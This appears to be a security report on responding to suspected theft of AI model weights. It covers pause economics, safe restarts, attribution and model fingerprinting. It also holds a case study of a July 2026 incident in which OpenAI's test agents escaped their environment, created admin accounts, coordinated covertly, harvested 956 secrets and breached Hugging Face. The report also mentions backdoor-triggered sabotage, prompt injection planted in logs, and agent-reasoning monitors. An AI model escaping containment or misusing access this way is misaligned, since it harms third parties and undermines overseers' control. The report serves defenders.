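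Even a very careful team is likely to miss a credential. A team that has to replace 5,000 credentials, with a 0.1 percent chance of overlooking each one, will miss five on average and has less than a 1 percent chance of missing none. It therefore needs a separate check at the end. It can list every account that can decrypt the weights or create another account, then look for credentials older than the incident. The team should delete credentials that appear unused instead of leaving them off the list. An alarm on the disabled credentials can also reveal an intruder who tries one later.

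### Whether to pause the training run

The playbook determines who may order a pause, but that person still needs a way to judge whether it is worth the cost. An idle hour on the illustrative cluster costs about $41,000 at the assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, so an idle day costs just under $1 million. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD/M365 Compromise* warns leaders that removing those intruders would take a network offline for several days, and SoS-VO's *CISA* puts it at three to five. A pause that long would cost the developer between $2.9 million and $4.9 million. A two-week pause would cost $13.8 million. OpenAI's partial pause lasted two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

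The assumed price is realistic for slightly older GPUs on a long contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 for the newest group of GPUs in November 2026. At that price, the daily cost would rise to $2.1 million, but $5.45 is an advertised price for short-term rental, and a developer with a large contract would probably pay less.

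A pause is worth its cost if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* × *t*,

where *p* is the chance of theft, *L* is the loss from a theft, *s* is the share of the expected loss that the pause would prevent, *c* is the cost per hour and *t* is the length of the pause in hours. The table assumes a loss of $200 million, roughly the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra.

| Chance of theft | Expected loss | Longest worthwhile pause if it prevents the whole loss | Longest worthwhile pause if it prevents 5 percent of the loss |
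|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $2 million | 2 days | 2.4 hours |
| 5 percent | $10 million | 10 days | 12 hours |
| 20 percent | $40 million | 41 days | 2 days |
| 50 percent | $100 million | 102 days | 5 days |

Comparing the cost of a pause with the whole expected loss overstates the case for pausing, because a pause can prevent only part of that loss. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that any stolen copy has already left, and that blocking outbound traffic and isolating the store would stop 90 percent of the remaining thefts. The pause would then prevent only 5 percent of the expected loss. If responders could not block the traffic or isolate the store, the pause might prevent 50 percent, and a 5 percent chance of theft would justify pausing for about five days. If responders strongly suspect that the weights left last month, they therefore have little reason to pause training now,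 unless the intruder may still have access.

The sum omits harm to other people, which is its most important gap. A thief could use the model for cyberattacks or other crimes, and the developer would not pay for most of the damage. The $200 million is also only a rough substitute for the developer's own loss, because the developer keeps its model but may lose its lead over competitors. A half-trained model might be worth much less to a thief, although each further day of training makes the next checkpoint more valuable.

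The calculation also leaves out sabotage. If an intruder has altered the training code, further training may be wasted, and the finished model could be dangerous. That risk can justify a pause even when responders are confident that no weights can leave.

A pause can cost more than the GPUs' rental price because it may delay a product. The developer may be unable to make up the lost time by renting more machines. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that short-term capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. The developer can recover some of the cost by moving clean servers to other work.

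If the developer decides to pause, then once investigators have copied the host memory they need, the training job can finish its current step and save a last checkpoint to storage that the intruder can't reach. With hourly checkpoints, an abrupt stop would lose half an hour of training on average, worth about $20,000, so responders shouldn't wait for an orderly stop if they think sabotage is under way.

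### Restarting safely

An intruder who could read the checkpoints may also have been able to change them. To check, the developer needs hashes recorded before the intrusion, or when it saved each checkpoint, and kept where the intruder couldn't alter them. Hashes calculated after the alert can reveal only changes made since then.

The simplest safe choice is a checkpoint from before the intruder arrived. In the earlier example of a 40-day intrusion, that would mean repeating up to 40 days of training, which would cost about $39 million. The developer can try to save some of that work by identifying which files could have affected the run. A running job keeps its weights in memory, so a altered checkpoint affects it only if the job later restarts from that file. But at one failure every three hours, the run would have restarted about 320 times in 40 days, so investigators would have many files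 to check.

If trustworthy hashes are missing, the developer can load a trusted checkpoint on clean machines, repeat the next hour of training with the same data and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. Each test on the full cluster costs about $41,000. Rounding causes small differences even without tampering, so the test detects crude changes better than subtle ones. Testing the model's behavior is not enough, since a sabotaged model may act normally until it receives a particular phrase.

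Checkpoint files can also carry malicious programs. Some formats, including one that PyTorch has long supported, allow a file to run code when a server opens it. Staff should open suspect files only on an isolated machine and copy the numbers into a format that can't contain code.

Staff also compare the training code with a copy from before the intrusion and review every later change, including changes to settings, training data and the scripts that start jobs. They then build new containers from the reviewed code on a clean machine, because the old containers could hold malicious changes that don't appear in the source code.

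CISA advises reinstalling a machine if an intruder altered it, but says this may be unnecessary if the intruder only viewed data and left no sign of a change. On a training cluster where the intruder had administrator rights, finding no sign of a change is weak evidence that nothing was changed, so rebuilding every server is safer. Once investigators have secured the disks they need, staff check the firmware, replace it if necessary and reinstall the software. If they could rebuild servers in batches of 256, at 45 minutes per batch, all 2,048 would take six hours and cost about $250,000 in idle GPU time. The rebuilt servers need a separate network so that machines not yet rebuilt can't infect them.

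Cloudflare went further with equipment for its new data center in Brazil, which the intruder had tried and failed to enter. It sent the equipment back to the manufacturers, who found nothing, and replaced it anyway. A developer could do the same with a few suspect servers, but replacing 16,384 GPUs during a shortage could take months.

The developer can then resume in stages:

1. One rebuilt server, with no internet connection, checks the hashes and opens the checkpoint files with the new keys.
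2. A group of 64 servers trains for an hour, and staff compare the results with those from before the intrusion.
3. The full cluster resumes training with outbound traffic still blocked.
4. After several quiet days, the developer reopens connections to a short list of outside addresses.

CISA leaves the decision to reconnect to senior leaders, who need to know which steps are unfinished and what risks remain. They should agree beforehand on what would stop the restart, such as an attempt to use an old credential, a hash that doesn't match or an unexplained external connection. If any of these occurred, the affected servers would go back into isolation, and investigators would copy their memory before anyone rebuilt them again.

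## How OpenAI and Hugging Face handled the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, not to steal a model. Even so, the two companies had to do much of the work that follows a suspected theft, including assessing alerts, preserving evidence, replacing keys and restricting access to model weights.

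Most public information about OpenAI's response comes from a report the company published on August 26. OpenAI's outside lawyers brought in CrowdStrike and other experts, who checked key findings. A separate review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, did not cover OpenAI's investigation or repairs, and the reviewers did not check the company's report.

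### Two alerts before the break-in

On the evening of Friday, June 26, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator access to an internal software server at OpenAI. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to the test, in which the agents were misusing the server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

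The responders had found out who was responsible, but not whether the test allowed their actions. In the Sunday-morning example, a planned security test counts as an innocent explanation only if it includes the account involved. A similar check on June 27 would have given OpenAI a reason to pause. Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told developers they should always be able to halt AI agents immediately. The staff decided not to stop this test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they lacked the means to do so.

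Eight days later, after the agents' activity had overloaded the server, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other changes. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI has since traced the agents' use of the server back to April 20, more than two months before the first alert, and the preserved storage probably helped. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) summarizes a conference talk by OpenAI and writes that the company deleted the agents' messages during this cleanup. Both accounts can be true if staff copied the storage before deleting the messages, and a custody record should show the order.

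OpenAI returned to normal operations too soon. It had a rebuilt server running at 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and a half hours after it opened the incident. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by 00:06 on July 8 agents had reached the internet by another route. Responders had closed the routes they knew about, but OpenAI acknowledges that the incident response leaders did not yet see why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another. Repairing the server did not address the agents' behavior, and OpenAI gave similar agents the same kind of test again.

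Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in two weeks later, since the agents used a different flaw to get out. But it would have given investigators eight more days to understand the problem.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The system flagged the intrusion by connecting several alerts, none of which was decisive on its own.

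Hugging Face closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, hired outside investigators and informed law enforcement. Its disclosure doesn't include the time of the first alert or the response time. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend coverage had been weak.

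Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to long extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the intrusion lasted about two and a half days inside the company's systems, and the investigation relied heavily on some of the agents' own logs. Staff had found these by luck, while stopping the intrusion, on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base.

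Investigators found about 17,600 actions in these logs from between July 9 and July 13, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. They compared the actions with records from Hugging Face's own servers to see which had succeeded. Language models decoded most of the material the agents had encrypted, listed the credentials involved and helped separate real damage from decoys. At one minute per action, one person would need about 293 hours, more than seven working weeks, just to read the list. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours, while such work would usually take days.

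The speed is useful only if the results are accurate, and the July 16 disclosure gives no error rate. Investigators can estimate one by checking a random sample against the original logs. If they check 300 actions and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. But 1 percent of 17,600 actions is 176, and a single overlooked credential may let an intruder return. Investigators should therefore check every exposed credential and large transfer themselves. An intruder can also plant text in the logs to mislead the model that reads them, so the model should have no internet access and no permission to change other systems.

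On July 16, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models. This did not rule out copying of private models, because reading a file does not alter it. By July 27, the company reported that the only customer content accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. If the recovered logs and the company's own records are complete, no one read the weights of customers' models, which answers the first of the four questions for those models.

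### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models accessed over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. A filter that checks only the text has little basis for distinguishing a victim's investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

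Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) presented the choice as a result of American safety restrictions, though Hugging Face says it is not arguing against them. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attack data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company. That would remain an advantage even if safety restrictions never blocked the use of hosted models, because sending logs to an outside provider during an investigation exposes credentials that staff may not have replaced yet.

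OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a program that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models, and announced this in its first public statement on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). By then Hugging Face had begun its reconstruction with open-weight models. Organizations should arrange such approval before an incident and also have a model they can run without anyone's approval.

A frontier developer can't assume that its own models will be available during an investigation. They may run on the cluster under investigation, or refuse the same requests as the public versions. In OpenAI's case, one of its own models had caused the incident. The developer can keep a model and a few GPU servers apart from its main network, with separate accounts, and test them on logs from an old intrusion. An older or weaker model is often good enough for sorting logs and can be easier to trust.

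### The July 19 alert and the matching credentials

OpenAI's third alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could have sent out 25 TB in that time, enough for six copies of the illustrative cluster's weights at 2 bytes per weight.

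Containment became much more thorough in the first hours of July 20, when responders disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. They also shut down six groups of containers and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI blocked all new runs of the test and, at first, all outbound traffic from the research machines involved. It then reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage.

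This broad approach avoided Cloudflare's mistake of disabling one account while the intruder kept another way in. But an administrator account that an agent created at 16:48 on July 19 remained until 00:55 the next day. OpenAI's description of the response doesn't say whether staff copied the machines' memory before reinstalling them. The timeline lists the deletion of some of the agents' containers and disks at 17:11, before responders began stopping the tests, so some volatile evidence may already have been lost.

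OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 (July 16, according to Willison), but only as a customer asking whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They asked Hugging Face to replace these credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in.

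Access tokens are usually long random strings, so the two companies would not have found the same ones by coincidence. But two unrelated intruders could have picked up a token that someone had accidentally published, and OpenAI's agents did use some credentials of that kind. OpenAI therefore treated the match as evidence of only a possible connection. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's software server and the same outside storage account. Unrelated intruders would be very unlikely to have all three in common.

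If the companies had compared technical details on July 17, they might have made the connection up to three days sooner, provided Hugging Face had already found the server name. Victims can compare stolen tokens without revealing them by exchanging their hashes. This is safe for long random tokens but not for ordinary passwords, which an outsider could guess and hash. OpenAI acted quickly once it knew of the connection, informing Hugging Face the same day and the public on July 21.

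### Locking down the weights

The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with this model family had stopped and that its weights were locked down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. The dates may differ because of the derived models, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

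On July 29 OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", so a search for busy models could easily have missed it. It is more reliable to register every checkpoint, and the model it came from, when the training job saves it. Staff can then check the register against the files in storage and the models loaded on every server. Without a register, staff can confirm only that they have locked down the copies they found.

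OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Fewer accounts can now read the weights, and researchers can't restart a model whose behavior the company doesn't yet understand. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it re-encrypted the files or only re-wrapped the data keys. Re-wrapping would not be enough if a data key was among the stolen secrets.

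In its account of the response, OpenAI says only that it locked down, isolated and rekeyed the weights. It doesn't say there whether the agents could read any weights, whether investigators looked for signs that they had, or whether any of the 956 secrets could unlock a checkpoint. If one could, and no record ruled out its use, the case would be a suspected theft at level 2 of the illustrative scale. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect customer data or the functionality and availability of its products, but copying weights would not affect any of these.

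Locking down the weights took three days from the discovery on July 20. That delay may be acceptable when the main concern is that someone will run the model again, but it would be far too long after a suspected theft, because someone can copy the weights out in minutes.

### OpenAI's revised response rules

OpenAI is expanding its use of monitors that read its agents' written reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so they no longer need proof of harm to stop a test. This is OpenAI's most concrete new rule, and it reverses the choice its staff made on June 27.

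The rule might not have applied on June 27, because that alert came from a network security tool rather than a monitor of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Thirty minutes is also a long time when weights are at risk. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the two limits together allow up to an hour, which is enough time to copy 4 TB out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A developer that adopts the rule for weights should still block outbound traffic immediately and use the half hour to decide about everything else. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, as well as tools to stop every test of a given type at once.

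OpenAI will add a broader protocol to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The protocol will set severity levels for suspicious behavior by models, specify which teams must take part, and clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart. These are the right decisions to assign in advance, but the published version doesn't yet name the people who hold these powers or their deputies, or set deadlines for them to act.

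The protocol deals with models that misbehave, and OpenAI introduced it partly because such incidents don't belong clearly to either safety or security. Staff may not know at first whether an unexplained read of a checkpoint came from a faulty AI agent, a dishonest employee or a foreign intruder, so they should respond the same way in the first hour.

### What a covert state theft would change

OpenAI and Hugging Face had advantages that a developer could not expect if a state's hackers quietly copied its weights.

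| What helped in July 2026 | What a covert theft would probably look like |
|---|---|
| The agents overloaded a server and took thousands of actions, most of which failed | A few actions through an account that may normally read the weights |
| OpenAI had records of its agents' reasoning and commands | No record of the intruder's plans |
| OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping its own tests | The intruder keeps working until responders close every way in |
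| Hugging Face recovered logs from the agents' outside machine | The intruder deletes such logs or keeps them out of reach |
| Another victim recognized the stolen credentials | There may be no other victim, or it may not know |

The private test dataset that the agents took from Hugging Face was also only 731 megabytes, about 1,400 times smaller than a 1 TB copy of the illustrative cluster's weights. The incident is therefore weak evidence of whether either company would notice a 1 TB transfer.

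Hugging Face could use the recovered logs to measure how much harder the investigation would have been without them, by counting how many of the 17,600 actions its own records would have revealed. A developer can run the same test as an exercise in which a team copies a dummy checkpoint and keeps a private list of everything it does. Investigators then work only from the company's logs, and the organizers compare the investigators' findings with the list.

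## Attributing the intrusion with government help

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July 2026 break-in to its source because the same credentials appeared in both investigations. After a covert theft, a developer may have only the address of a rented server and the name of a hijacked account. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an intrusion and for whom, has four levels: the machine that connected, the operator who controlled it, the organization the operator worked for, and any state behind that organization. A company can often identify the machine from its own records but can rarely identify the state without a government's help.

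### From the machine to the state

| Level | What the company may hold | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Addresses in flow records, malware, login times | The server's contents, rental and payment records, the same server in other victims' logs |
| Operator | Commands, habits, mistakes, working hours; for an employee, badge and laptop records | Intercepted messages, account holders' names, searches of homes and devices |
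| Organization | The choice of targets, similarities to published cases | Informants, company and bank records, evidence from other victims |
| State | Whether the theft suits a government's aims | Intercepted orders, contracts, human sources |

The machine is usually a server that the intruder rented or hijacked, so its location is weak evidence of where the intruder is. The hosting company may know who paid for it but will rarely tell another company, and breaking into the server to look is generally a crime. American investigators can require a provider to preserve its records for 90 days, then another 90, while they seek a court order for the contents. An intruder can delete a rented server in a minute, which is a strong reason to call investigators early. Governments can also take an intruder's websites offline. In June 2026 the FBI and the Justice Department (2026) disabled 13 websites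 that they linked to suspected Chinese agents.

Working hours are a weak clue to an operator's country. Someone active from 01:00 to 10:00 UTC could be working from nine to six in Beijing, Singapore, Manila or Perth, and an AI agent can work at any hour. Habits are more useful for judging whether two intrusions had the same operator.

Security companies each use their own names for the groups they track, based on the intrusions they have seen. In an alert, CISA (2025) noted that activity by Chinese state-sponsored hackers overlapped with groups the industry calls Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA and RedMike. Overlapping groups are not necessarily identical, so a match with one of these names is only a lead. CISA and its partners based their findings on investigations in several countries, which no single victim could have carried out.

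The people who carry out an intrusion may also work for a private company that serves a state. TechRadar's *US warns Chinese tech firms may have ties to notorious cyber espionage* describes an advisory that the US issued with Britain and other countries about Chinese firms that supply China's Ministry of State Security. Such a firm might also steal for itself or for another customer, so proof that its employees broke in would not establish that the ministry had asked for the weights.

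### False flags, shared tools and confidence

A false flag is evidence that an intruder plants to make investigators blame someone else. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained a header copied from North Korean malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the header did not fit the rest of the program. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Intruders also take over one another's equipment. In 2019 the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that a Russian group called Turla had used Iranian hackers' tools and servers, so a victim who looked only at those could easily have blamed Iran.

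Tools that many groups share are weak evidence of who is responsible, even when nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 percent chance that a certain group is responsible, then find a tool that the group uses in 80 percent of its intrusions. If other intruders use it in 40 percent of theirs, the probability rises only to 33 percent. Finding instead a private server that appears in 30 percent of the group's intrusions and 0.1 percent of others would raise the probability from 20 percent to almost 99 percent, unless someone else has hijacked the server.

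Intelligence agencies give fixed meanings to words that express probability. In the American standard, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means at least 95 percent. The British scale is similar. "High confidence" describes the quality of the evidence instead, so an agency can have high confidence that something is only likely.

Uncertainty also accumulates from one level to the next. If investigators are 95 percent sure who the operator is, 90 percent sure that this operator worked for a particular firm, and 60 percent sure that a state directed the firm, the whole account has only about a 51 percent chance of being right. A developer should therefore report its confidence at each level separately.

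### Whom to call and what they can return

In the United States, the developer should first call the FBI, preferably an agent in the local field office whose number is already in the playbook. A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of investigating significant cyber incidents and made the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, responsible for helping victims protect their systems. The NSA can compare the intruder's addresses and tools with foreign intelligence. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and CNMF, 2026) lists the FBI's online complaint center, its field offices and an NSA email address as contacts, but an online form is too slow while data may still be leaving.

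A developer in Britain calls the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and helps victims of nationally significant incidents. The National Crime Agency investigates serious cybercrime. An international company should tell each government which others it has called, so that the agencies can coordinate.

Agencies usually ask when the incident happened, what kind of activity it involved, which equipment it affected and whom they can contact. After a suspected theft of weights, they also need to know whether the intruder is still active, how much data may have left, where it went and what the model can do. They rarely need the weights themselves, because hashes of the checkpoint files can identify an exact copy on a seized server, though not a copy that the thief has rounded or compressed.

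In return, the agencies may provide other addresses that the intruder uses, warn that the same group has entered another company, or recover the server's contents. Court orders take time, and requests to foreign governments can take months. An agency may also have to remove secret sources from an answer before sharing it. Staff shortages also cause delays. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said that CISA was sending fewer alerts because it had less money and staff.

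According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the White House made broader promises to AI companies in an April 2026 memo. It said it would warn them about foreign campaigns, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Its 2025 AI Action Plan had called for a dedicated AI information-sharing center under the Department of Homeland Security. A developer should include such a center in its playbook only if someone there answers calls at night. Until then, members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another directly.

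### The information-sharing law that expires on December 11

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA) reduces the legal risk of sharing signs of an intrusion. Roll Call says the Act limits companies' liability, including under antitrust law, when they share such information with the federal government or one another. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the Act has protections concerning how regulators use the information.

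These protections apply only to certain technical information, and the company must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. When a company shares information with the government, the protection from lawsuits generally covers only what it sends through the Department of Homeland Security's system. A company can lawfully call the FBI directly, but it should ask its lawyers whether to send the same technical information through that system as well.

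As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force but is set to expire on December 11. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The February 2026 renewal applied retroactively to the earlier gap (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), and a later stopgap set the current expiry date. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal in committee because he wants the law to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

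If the Act lapses, a company can still report a crime, but sharing with competitors would be harder, since lawyers might want to review each exchange while an intruder is moving from one company to the next. A developer should have its lawyers approve two standard lists of what staff may share, one for when the Act is in force and one for when it is not. Addresses and malware from a theft of weights fit the Act's existing definitions fairly well. Distillation fits less clearly, and Daniel wants Congress to add it.

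### Why a company might hesitate

A company may fear losing control of the response. The FBI might prefer to watch the intruder for longer, while the company needs to block outbound traffic immediately. Calling the FBI does not normally oblige a victim to leave the connection open, and the incident lead should explain at the outset that the block will stay. Publicity is harder to control, because a government may later name the intruder at a time that suits its diplomacy. A call does not automatically bring publicity, however. The FBI declined to comment on OpenAI's July incident, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

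When its answer is classified, an agency might tell one employee with a security clearance that a foreign state is responsible, but forbid that employee to tell the incident lead why. The company should ask for something its staff can use, such as an IP address, a file hash or a range of dates to search. It should record any unexplained conclusion as the government's view, separately from its own findings.

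Lawyers may worry that information given to investigators will reach regulators or people suing the company. The 2015 Act reduces this risk, and in Britain the NCSC agreed in 2023 not to pass a victim's information to the data protection regulator without the victim's consent. Withholding information gives the company limited protection, because some reports are mandatory. If the case goes to trial, American law lets the owner of a trade secret file a sealed request asking the court to keep it confidential. The company can reduce its exposure further by giving investigators logs and short extracts instead of full memory images.

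Foreign customers may suspect that the company is giving their data to an intelligence agency, and European privacy law may restrict what it can send. A written agreement should limit voluntary sharing to records of the intrusion, with customers' data removed. Foreign employees may fear becoming suspects because of where they were born. Investigators should choose whom to examine based on their access and conduct, and apply the same criteria to everyone. This is fairer and avoids overlooking a thief who doesn't fit the expected profile.

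### The Linwei Ding case

An insider investigation begins at the operator level, because the company already has a named suspect. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software it uses to train large models.

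According to the 2024 indictment, Ding avoided detection by pasting text from internal files into the notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal Google account. In early December 2023, Google noticed a later upload to a second personal account. Ding told a company investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google did not yet know about the first account. It searched his full network history at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

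With hindsight, Google should have searched the whole history before interviewing Ding, and secured his laptop and accounts instead of asking him to delete anything. The badge records also show that investigators can't assume the person using a credential is its owner. They should compare badge scans with camera footage, travel records, laptop locations and login approvals. The same comparison can clear an employee whose password an outsider has stolen.

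An insider can also get around a short list of permitted outside addresses by using a personal account at an approved provider. Ding's personal accounts, for example, were with Google itself. A developer therefore needs to control which accounts its machines can reach at each approved provider. A 1 TB set of weights is too large to paste into a notes app, but a researcher with permission to load the weights could send them to a personal storage account if nothing prevents it.

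In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions and upheld the others. Both charges require proof of theft, but espionage also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government". The judge thought the evidence did suggest intent from September to December 2023, but the main copying had ended months earlier. Investigators therefore need to date an insider's outside contacts as carefully as the copying.

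Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, fined $2,500 and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The restitution would cover the cost of less than five idle hours on the illustrative cluster. A theft conviction can bring a much longer sentence, even without an espionage charge. The Justice Department reports that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files, including missile-detection technology, was sentenced to 46 months after pleading guilty to one count of theft.

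Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him in October. The government could thus act against his business network without proving in court that he had worked for the Chinese state.

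### The September 2026 distillation advisory

The American government's September 2026 advisory on distillation attributes the activity to organizations, naming six companies. Anthropic had already accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, earlier in the year of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. The NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the activity was "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies used "likely" in its standard sense, they saw a 55 to 80 percent chance that the government knew about the activity, which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered it.

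The agencies list the American models they believe each company used, which lets developers check the accusations against their own logs. But the advisory says that DeepSeek drew on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have been referring loosely to later versions of DeepSeek's models. Even so, such errors make an attribution easier to dismiss, so a developer should check the dates of any evidence it supplies.

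China's foreign ministry called US accusations of malicious AI distillation unfounded (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A state accused of stealing weights could hardly defend theft as a normal practice, so it would probably deny involvement. The victim would then need stronger evidence of who carried out the intrusion.

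### What attribution changes in the response

Attribution can give responders new places to look. If the FBI connects an intrusion to a known group, investigators can search old logs for that group's other addresses and tools, and may find that the intrusion began months earlier than they thought. A skilled group is likely to have several ways back in, which justifies monitoring for longer after the developer has replaced its keys. A seized server could settle whether the thief had a usable copy. The thief's identity also affects which other companies may be at risk and whether prosecution or sanctions are realistic.

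Containment is the same whoever is responsible, so responders should never delay it to improve an attribution. Identifying the intruder also does not confirm a theft, because a state's hackers may have entered the network without taking the weights. The company can close a case without an attribution.

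## Testing whether another model is a stolen copy

A developer may come across a suspicious model before it knows who took its weights, or whether anyone did. The model might appear for download, on a seized server or behind a competitor's chatbot. To find out where it came from, investigators use model fingerprints, which are measurable properties of a model that survive copying. The evidence is much stronger if they have the suspicious model's weights than if they can only query it. If the developer never released its own weights, a match normally confirms the theft.

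### Comparing the weights

Investigators first compare file hashes, which no longer match if a thief has saved the weights in another format. They then compare the weights themselves, after rounding the developer's checkpoint in the same way as the suspect's. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, often changes the weights very little. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, by the South Korean startup Sionic AI, compared one small set of weights in the open model GLM-4.5-Air with the same set in INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning had altered about 96 percent of these values in the earliest layers, yet the correlation between the two sets was still about 1.0.

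A high correlation must be compared with a baseline, since unrelated models can also resemble one another. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a test that provides one in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which calculates one number from the layer's input. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason for unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in an unrelated one. Fine-tuning usually keeps the units in their original order.

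The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then measures how well the order agrees:

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*h*(*h*² − 1)],

where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between a unit's position and its match's position. The result is 1 if every unit matches its counterpart, and close to 0 on average for unrelated models.

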